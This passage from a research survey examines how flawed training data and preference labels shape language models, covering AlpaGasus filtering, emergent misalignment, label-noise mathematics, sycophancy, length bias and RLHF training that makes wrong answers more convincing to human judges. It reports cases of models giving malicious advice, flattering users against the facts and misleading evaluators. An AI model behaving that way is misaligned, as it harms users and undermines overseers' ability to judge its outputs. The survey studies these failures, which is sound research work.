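*AlpaGasus* (2023) is the best-known attempt to clean Alpaca's data automatically. Chen, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of every example from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models on this subset with Alpaca's own training script.

GPT-4 rated AlpaGasus above Alpaca on all four sets of test prompts. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, because position tends to affect an AI judge's ratings. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions' answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won on 63, tied on 64 and lost on 33. If the models were equally good, a split this lopsided would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than AlpaGasus, so the gain did not come simply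 from using less data.

Another result in the paper makes it doubtful that wrong answers had been limiting Alpaca's performance. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples and removed only the 13,000 with the lowest scores, which should have included most of the serious errors. The resulting model beat Alpaca on two test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. Most of the improvement therefore came from also dropping some 30,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded 4 out of 5. Either those grades missed many errors, or the filter was selecting for something besides accuracy.

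Style is one possible explanation. ChatGPT chose the examples and GPT-4 judged the results, and two models from the same company may rate the same kind of answer highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of the same student model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the teachers judge the students. In four of six pairings, the win rate a judge gave its own student was on average 16% to 28% above the mean of the win rates the two judges gave that student. In the other two, which paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the effect was close to zero.

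This exact kind of favouritism can't explain why AlpaGasus beat Alpaca, because both models imitated text-davinci-003. The win could still arise because the grader and the judge rate the same kinds of answers highly. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the filtering with Claude 2, which comes from a different company, the resulting model again beat Alpaca on three of the four test sets. The human votes also agree with GPT-4's.

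Results from a simpler filter cast more doubt on the accuracy grades. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. ChatGPT's underlying model had given most of them only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have removed those. Yet a model trained on the 1,000 longest beat one trained on the 1,000 highest-graded, according to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

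AI judges tend to rate long answers higher, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the result. Their model also beat one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, winning 46% of comparisons and losing 28%, with the rest tied, although the two models wrote answers of similar length. People told to ignore length preferred Zhao and colleagues' model to the original Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. Filtering Alpaca's data produced answers that people liked better, but these experiments do not show that the benefit came from removing errors.

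### Habits inherited from the teacher

Such filters grade one example at a time, so they can miss a pattern that all the examples share. These shared patterns are the second way instruction examples can bias a model, and they are how the human feedback behind text-davinci-003 could reach Alpaca. Collecting more answers from the same teacher doesn't help. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that student models in general can inherit a teacher's persistent errors even when data are abundant.

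Shimabucoro and colleagues measured how student models change when trained on a teacher model's answers. They had LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral, a larger model, answer Alpaca's 52,000 prompts, and trained three students on each set of answers. The students changed considerably even though the prompts were neutral. When LLaMA 2 13B was trained on LLaMA 2 7B's answers, its disability bias score rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. The students' preferences when judging answers also moved toward their teachers'. After training on LLaMA 2 7B's answers, Mixtral picked answers from LLaMA-based models 4 percentage points more often and agreed with human judgments 10 points less often.

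However, the students did not inherit every change from their teachers. Some students became less biased even though their teacher was more biased. LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral both wrote answers more than twice as long after learning from each other, which is hard to explain if each was copying the other's length. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six combinations, and Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that the students may have been forgetting their earlier safety training. A new bias in a student therefore doesn't prove that its teacher had the same one.

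In a more controlled study of sycophancy, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model could answer correctly, then objected to the answers. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Much of its DPO data consisted of pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

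To check that this difference was the cause, the researchers trained the student on those pairs alone. It gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Yet only 11 conversations in the dataset, or 0.004%, had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Deleting up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

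Alpaca-style training seems less exposed to this problem. When Blank and colleagues trained the student only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. DPO trains the student on the difference between two writers' answers, which can magnify a trait that is barely noticeable in either set.

In an effect called subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, when a teacher told to be obsessed with cats writes only sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for models whose makers train every parameter, as Alpaca's did.

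Training on correct answers can also cause problems. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* reports an argument from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If a model has no knowledge of the Han Solo spin-off film, training it to answer "Solo" may teach it about that film, but may also teach it to produce a title whether or not it knows one. A small model that imitates a more knowledgeable one is trained on thousands of such examples. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it implies that correcting every factual error in Alpaca's data would not necessarily stop the model trained on it from making things up.

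### When bad advice spreads

The faults discussed so far have had fairly local effects. For example, a model that learned from wrong medians might get other medians wrong. But in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security holes led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines as an increase in bad behaviour that appears outside the subject of the training data and isn't just a loss of ability.

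Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write correct and deliberately incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then tuned other copies of GPT-4o on them. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found the effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B too, where tuning on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

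The OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000, to find out how much bad data causes broad misbehaviour. The misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad.

They traced the behaviour to a pattern of activity inside the model that is also strong when it processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the copies tuned on bad answers behave better. A plausible explanation is that the base model learned to imitate many kinds of people, and imitating someone who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit thousands of bad answers. The pattern was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although tests detected no misbehaviour at that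 level.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o in four fields. In their conclusion, they warn of a dramatic drop in performance and safety when just 10% of the data is wrong, which contradicts their results section, where they describe the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant. The plotted results support the milder claim, with noticeable misalignment only above 75% wrong data and none for code. They also used the original GPT-4o to represent 100% correct data instead of tuning a copy on correct answers, so any gap between it and the other models could come partly from the tuning itself.

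So there is no single safe share of bad data, and the figures may not apply to ordinary mistakes. The OpenAI team deliberately had GPT-4o write bad answers. When they instead used naturally wrong maths solutions and insecure code that people had written, fewer than 1% of answers from models that still wrote coherently were misaligned. The toxic persona pattern also showed little activity. This suggests that honest mistakes don't teach a model to act maliciously.

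The evidence for that is limited, though. Models tuned on human-written data, good or bad, could begin to ramble within five to ten training steps, so the test is weak evidence about longer training. Alpaca's wrong medians resemble these honest mistakes more than deliberate bad advice, but none of these experiments tested Alpaca's own errors for emergent misalignment.

### Quality against quantity

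The results of AlpaGasus only partly support "quality over quantity", the slogan it made popular. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 or all 9,000 of the selected examples, the largest set gave the best model, so more data still helped when the quality was the same. The 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus also scored lower than the model trained on the unfiltered data on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (38.8% against 40.9%). Its coding was weaker too, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the filter removing 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of examples overall.

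Ouyang, T and Jin advise developers to do less tuning unless they can guarantee the quality of their data. Their results support checking data in fields such as health and law, but are too inconsistent to support avoiding tuning in general.

The OpenAI team gives narrower advice, which is to check most carefully the data that a model sees near the end of training. A little good data from any field could suppress the broad misbehaviour of a model that insecure code had made malicious. Tuning the model on just 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and 120 examples of good health advice cut it to 0.5%. But with longer training, the model tuned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one tuned on secure code.

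## Do random labelling errors bias a model or only weaken it?

A wrong instruction example gives a model a wrong answer to copy, while a wrong preference label changes how often one answer appears to beat another. If labelling errors are equally common for every pair of answers, the better answer still wins most of its comparisons, but by a smaller margin. If errors are more common for some kinds of judgment than for others, random errors can bias the model even when no annotator shares that bias.

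### When every label is equally likely to be wrong

Suppose a careful annotator would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a slip then reverses the label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. The dataset records a win for A when the annotator preferred A and did not slip, or preferred B and did:

recorded preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If 90% of clean labels prefer response A to response B, and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A is preferred in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the resulting labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability p corresponds to a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap is 2.20 with clean labels and 1.05 with the errors. A still scores higher than B, but its lead is less than half as large.

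Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* and tested it on a simulated pair of answers, one of which was always better. The reward model they trained gave the better answer about an 80% chance of winning when they flipped 20% of the labels, and about 60% when they flipped 40%.

Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives:

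recorded preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

A random error rate of 20% moves every preference 40% of the way towards an even split, but no preference reverses until more than half the labels are wrong.

Random labelling errors shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. At a 20% error rate, even a unanimous preference looks like 80%, so no learned reward gap can exceed 1.39. A 99% preference should produce a gap of 4.60 but produces only 1.35, not far above the 1.05 for a 90% preference. The reward model still gives the stronger preference a larger gap, but it loses most of the difference between the two.

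Errors also make labels less informative. An error rate of e shrinks a measured preference to 1 − 2e of its true size, so detecting it takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Developers rarely collect enough labels to average out the errors in a single pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that measuring one pair's p to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 35 to 97 labels for values of p between 0.1 and 0.9, but public datasets usually have only one label per pair. Random errors therefore cancel only to the extent that the reward model learns from many similar pairs together, rather than memorizing individual labels along with their errors.

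### When some judgments are harder than others

Suppose annotators care equally about accuracy and style. When two answers differ only in accuracy, they would choose the accurate one 90% of the time if they judged correctly, and likewise for style. But spotting a false claim takes knowledge, so they misjudge accuracy 30% of the time and style only 5%.

| Quality | True preference | Error rate | Recorded preference | Learned score gap |
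|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Style | 0.90 | 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 |

(It is a coincidence that 0.66 appears twice in the first row.) Style now has about 2.7 times as much weight as accuracy in the reward, although the annotators value them equally and every mistake was unintentional. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong weights.

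The damage appears when accuracy and polish conflict. If their scores are added, a polished answer with a false claim should tie with a clumsy but accurate one. But the learned scores put the polished answer ahead by 1.15, so the reward model gives it a 76% chance of being preferred. If the starting model produced both answers equally often, training at an optimization pressure of k = 4 would make the polished answer about 100 times as likely as the accurate one.

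Labelling noise can be uniform, with the same error rate for every pair, or item-dependent, with a rate that varies with the prompt and the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models item-dependent noise by giving each pair its own e in the formula above. An average error rate can then be misleading. An average of 10% could mean that every pair has a 10% risk of being mislabelled, or that a tenth of the pairs are always mislabelled, in which case the model learns the opposite of the truth about those pairs.

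Errors that favour a trait can create a preference between two equally good answers, whereas either kind of flipping leaves them tied, whatever the value of e. If annotators default to the longer answer 20% of the time and otherwise choose each equally often, the longer one wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons and gets a score lead of 0.41 despite being no better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn errors like these because they push in the same direction across similar prompts.

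### How much noise can training survive?

Gao and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. They tuned a language model with 770 million parameters either to summarize Reddit posts or to continue conversations from Anthropic's dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. A much larger reward model, trained on human preference labels for the same task, scored every answer. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, so they could set the exact share of wrong labels, from 5% to 50%.

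Three kinds of noise produced the wrong labels. The simplest reversed a fixed share of labels at random. "Stochastic" noise divided the gap between two answers' scores by a number called the temperature, then drew the winner at random using the Bradley-Terry formula. "Gaussian" noise added a random amount to each score and picked the answer with the higher total. Stochastic and Gaussian noise both caused the most errors between answers with similar scores.

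After training the model on these labels with DPO, Gao and colleagues measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored its answer above the starting model's. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Their abstract's warning that 10 more points of noise can lower performance by 30 points therefore applies only at high noise levels. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%. At 50% noise, the win rate fell below 50%, because the labels were random and contained no information but DPO still moved the model away from its starting behaviour.

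One plausible reason for the curve's shape is that the number of labels needed grows faster as noise increases. It less than doubles when noise rises from 10% to 20%, but quadruples when noise rises from 40% to 45%.

Wang and colleagues found a gentler decline with newer models. They flipped labels uniformly in the same two kinds of data, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and used GPT-5 as the judge. With DPO, flipping the first 20% of labels lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points, and flipping the next 20% lowered it by another 8 to 11. All four DPO win rates stayed above 50%. They also trained separate reward models and used each to pick the best of 20 answers. When the reward model was trained on the conversation data with 40% of labels flipped, the chosen answers beat the Qwen model's default answers only 44% of the time.

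These flips came on top of whatever errors the datasets already had. If 20% of the labels had been wrong to begin with, flipping 40% of all labels at random would have raised the share of wrong labels to 44%.

### What a win rate can miss

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three noise types at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three favours a trait such as length or flattery. Stochastic noise doesn't even change the relative weights of accuracy and style, because fitting Bradley-Terry to its labels divides every score by the temperature. The experiment was also unlikely to show much difference between the types, since all three cause small losses at low rates and make the labels random at 50%.

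Even if the researchers had included noise that favoured one kind of answer, a win rate might not have revealed the bias, because it counts only how many answers win, not what they have in common. The large reward model was also trained on human labels, so any preference its annotators shared counted as correct in both the training labels and the test.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran a more direct test by planting a bias they could measure. They signed each answer in a preference dataset with a first name that readers associate with women or men. Sixty simulated annotators, most of whom favoured women's names, then compared the answers. Given two equally good answers, an annotator with the average bias would choose the one signed with a woman's name about 73% of the time.

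The starting model, which had half a billion parameters, signed with a woman's name 50% of the time. This rose to 96% after DPO, but only to 55% in a second version trained with a correction for the annotators' bias. When Ferrara and colleagues removed the signatures, an AI judge gave the two trained versions' answers nearly the same score, −2.63 and −2.66. A model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern.

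Removing the signatures deliberately hid the bias from the judge, but the judge might have missed it anyway. There is nothing wrong with a single answer signed with a woman's name, and the bias is visible only when someone counts the names across many answers. If the judge has the same preferences as the annotators, it can even score a bias as an improvement. In a separate test of answer length that Ferrara and colleagues ran with the larger model, the judge ranked the training methods in order of answer length.

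### Which kind of error do real datasets contain?

Researchers still often test methods on uniform noise, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping the labels on a fixed proportion of pairs as a standard protocol. This protocol is easy to reproduce, but real errors are not uniform. Pan and colleagues say that noise in preference data typically varies by item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also treats errors concentrated in close comparisons as more realistic than uniform noise.

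Lin and colleagues tested for this in 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They sorted the pairs by the gap between the two answers' reward-model scores and had GPT-4 compare each pair twelve times. In the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4's votes were often split, and where they were, it matched the original label less than half the time. In the 20% with the largest gaps, it matched the label 83% of the time.

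The test is partly circular because the reward model was trained on the same labels, so a wrong label could itself have narrowed a pair's score gap. Still, *RLTHF* (2025) also found wrong human labels among the hardest pairs in both Anthropic's data and the Reddit summaries.

Subject matter also seems to make a difference, since harmlessness labels had less support than helpfulness labels in Yeh and colleagues' audit. Annotators give little weight to factual accuracy, which also fits the accuracy-and-style example. Some errors probably favour particular traits too, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found superficial features unevenly spread between chosen and rejected answers.

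Xu and colleagues tested how much item-dependent noise matters by flipping labels according to features of each pair, such as the answers' lengths, and then training with DPO. The table shows their win rates beside Wang and colleagues' win rates for uniform flips. A win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the model it started from.

| Training data and model | Noise | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
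|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, Llama 3B | Uniform | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Uniform | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| HH_Golden, Pythia 1B | Item-dependent | 87 | 30 | 27 |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B | Item-dependent | 67 | 56 | 64 |

On HH_Golden, a dataset in which preferred and rejected answers differ sharply, flipping 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 34%. The model still identified the better answer in 93.5% of test pairs, but it wrote worse answers than before DPO. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was almost back to normal at 40% noise, but accuracy on test pairs had dropped from 68% to 52%, barely better than guessing. A developer who tracked only one of these measures could have missed serious damage to one of the models.

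The collapse on HH_Golden does not prove that item-dependent noise is worse, because Xu and colleagues did not test uniform flips on the same data. Their results do show that the tolerance Gao and colleagues found does not always hold. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback won only 46% of comparisons at 20% noise.

The best side-by-side comparison uses simulated robots, not language models. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained robots to move using comparisons between short clips of their behaviour, with a method designed to filter out uniform noise. On a running task with 40% of labels wrong, the robot scored an average of 309 when the errors were uniform and 270 when they fell on the clips with the most similar movements, which is not a clear difference given the variation between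 runs. When the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least sure about, the robot scored 2, having learned essentially nothing.

In another task, a model learned to balance a pole on a cart even though the small AI judge labelling its training data was wrong 46% of the time. When errors at the same rate were spread evenly across all comparisons, the model failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that the judge made most of its mistakes when comparing nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm.

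That is reassuring only if answers that look alike are about equally good. An annotator who doesn't check citations can mistake an invented one for a real one, so labelling errors can cluster in pairs of answers that look similar but differ greatly in accuracy.

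## How do annotators' shared leanings become flattery, length and false confidence?

Uniform random errors weaken a preference in the labels without reversing it, but a taste that most annotators share biases the labels in one direction. If annotators tend to choose the longer, more flattering or more confident answer, a reward model will score those traits as if they were quality. Optimizing the language model against those scores can then make the traits far more common in its answers than they were in the answers annotators preferred.

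*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training makes a trait more common if, among the starting model's own answers to a prompt, those with the trait tend to have higher rewards.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

In the ideal formula for RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(k·r), where r is the answer's reward and k is the optimization pressure. For any single prompt, it follows that:

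rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

Here g is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it, and Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it simplifies to:

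Cov(g, e^(k·r)) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that show the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it.

Suppose a user is mistaken and the starting model agrees with them half the time. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, agreement then scores 0.41 higher, and each unit of k multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. At k = 1, the model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' preference rate. At k = 5, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

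The factor p(1 − p) means training changes little when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. If it agreed with the user 2% of the time, the same preference would raise this to 3% at k = 1 and 13% at k = 5.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that agreement will increase, because the sizes of the scores matter as well as the number of comparisons each side wins. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Annotators would still prefer the agreeing answer in 67% of comparisons. But as k grows, the excellent corrections come to outweigh all other answers, and the model learns to give them.

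| Optimization pressure (k) | Agreement when annotators always prefer it 60% to 40% | Agreement when a tenth of corrections are excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 15% |
| 5 | 88% | under 0.1% |

The shared preference behind flattery is for agreement with the user, whatever the user believes. Annotators could reward agreement with a user who supports a tax and also with one who opposes it, so a dataset with equal numbers of both users would still teach the model to agree. Annotators may do this because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues expect shared mistakes to matter most when annotators write the prompts themselves.

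### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues added a wrong guess from the user to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. They scored the answers with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

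These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but not reliably. The 30% to 40% figure is rough because the two instructions may have produced different tones, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt had a wrong answer. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing is harmless.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test the predicted effect of optimization. In this method, a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N stands in for a larger k. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the other prompts.

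The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which makes this result less surprising. But it sorted the prompts using answers that a different model had written on request, so the test does show that the score gap carries over to ordinary answers. A version of the answering model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised version.

### Agreement

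*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that annotators reward agreement. It first showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

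The researchers then looked for a cause in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these comparisons. It predicted 71% of new choices correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

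Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. Under the formula, an effect this small could still matter. If an agreeing answer wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, a model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 77% of the time at k = 5.

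Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts about 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

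These percentages come from an unusually hard test. Each endorsement was the one another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while people wrote the corrections without adding any detail. The 95% may therefore partly reflect a preference for more detailed answers.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. One form of sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it. This became less common when researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, but more common during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. The covariance result allows for this because the effect depends on the prompts and the starting model's answers as well as the reward model.

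More recent work has challenged the idea that annotators generally like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They had an AI judge assess how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries.

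| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Annotators' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the preference varied by dataset. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 3 points in Anthropic's data, and 2 points in the other direction in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend a good deal on whom developers ask and what they ask them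 to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. That is a fair description of the labels, but the researchers did not train models on them. The 59% in two of the datasets is close to the 60% in the worked example, which was enough to produce a strong habit. As the researchers note, a model could also learn to agree by being rewarded for it when users are right, and then agree with users who are wrong.

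AI judges can introduce the same lean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate users' views. The researchers then trained a small Llama model against judges that used criteria for 20 such values, and comparison models against judges that favoured the opposite of each value. After 10 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the comparison models, and after 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

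Newer models vary widely in how often they agree unduly with users. On 3,298 prompts designed to invite such agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The average was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a higher figure from 2025, when models from seven families agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 64% of the time on average. The prompts and models differ, so the two results do not show a trend. But rates near zero in some recent models suggest that training on feedback does not inevitably produce sycophancy.

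### Length

Long answers can be more informative, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three datasets. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to open-ended questions, had labels from annotators. Of the other two, one used votes on a technical forum and the other used automatically generated preferences.

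On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward also rose, but only 2% of that gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. For the automatic preferences, 27% of the gain remained, and for the forum votes, 53%.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and gave the highest reward to answers of 156 tokens. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model.

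AI judges' own tendency to favour long answers can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone did better with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that this model had to become more descriptive, rather than just pad its answers with repetition, because training also penalized drift from the starting model.

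Annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers traced this to how the reward model learned. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs, and the pairs on which it was confident were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. Its confident errors also usually favored the longer answer.

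A reward model can exaggerate a preference before optimization begins. Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this because it assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that fits them as well as possible. Real reward models have limited data, and length is much easier to learn from a few thousand comparisons than accuracy is. This fits the observation in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement than to factual correctness.

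### Confidence that hides errors

A confident tone can please annotators and stop them from noticing mistakes. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave several 2023 models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the answers that contained factual errors. The researchers checked a subset more carefully themselves.

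| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, their lowest rate for any kind of instruction, while the researchers found errors in 24.6% of them. That gap is too large to be chance. The researchers also found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers, about half the rate for authoritative ones, but this difference could be chance because they checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each.

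Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also strongly correlated (0.68). If annotators like confidence for its own sake, it raises an answer's rating both directly and by hiding mistakes that would have lowered the rating.

The evidence that training then makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But it differed from them in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

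### Answers that convince without being right

A model can also learn to make a wrong answer look right in ways that are harder to name than length or tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how often people approved of a model's answers and how often the answers were correct.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version using a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another using a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They asked 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write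 their own tests.

Reinforcement learning barely improved correctness in either task, but approval rose by 6 and 9 percentage points for the two question-answering models and by 14 points for the programming model. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the specialized reward model and from 47% to 70% with the general one. In programming, this share rose by 18 points.

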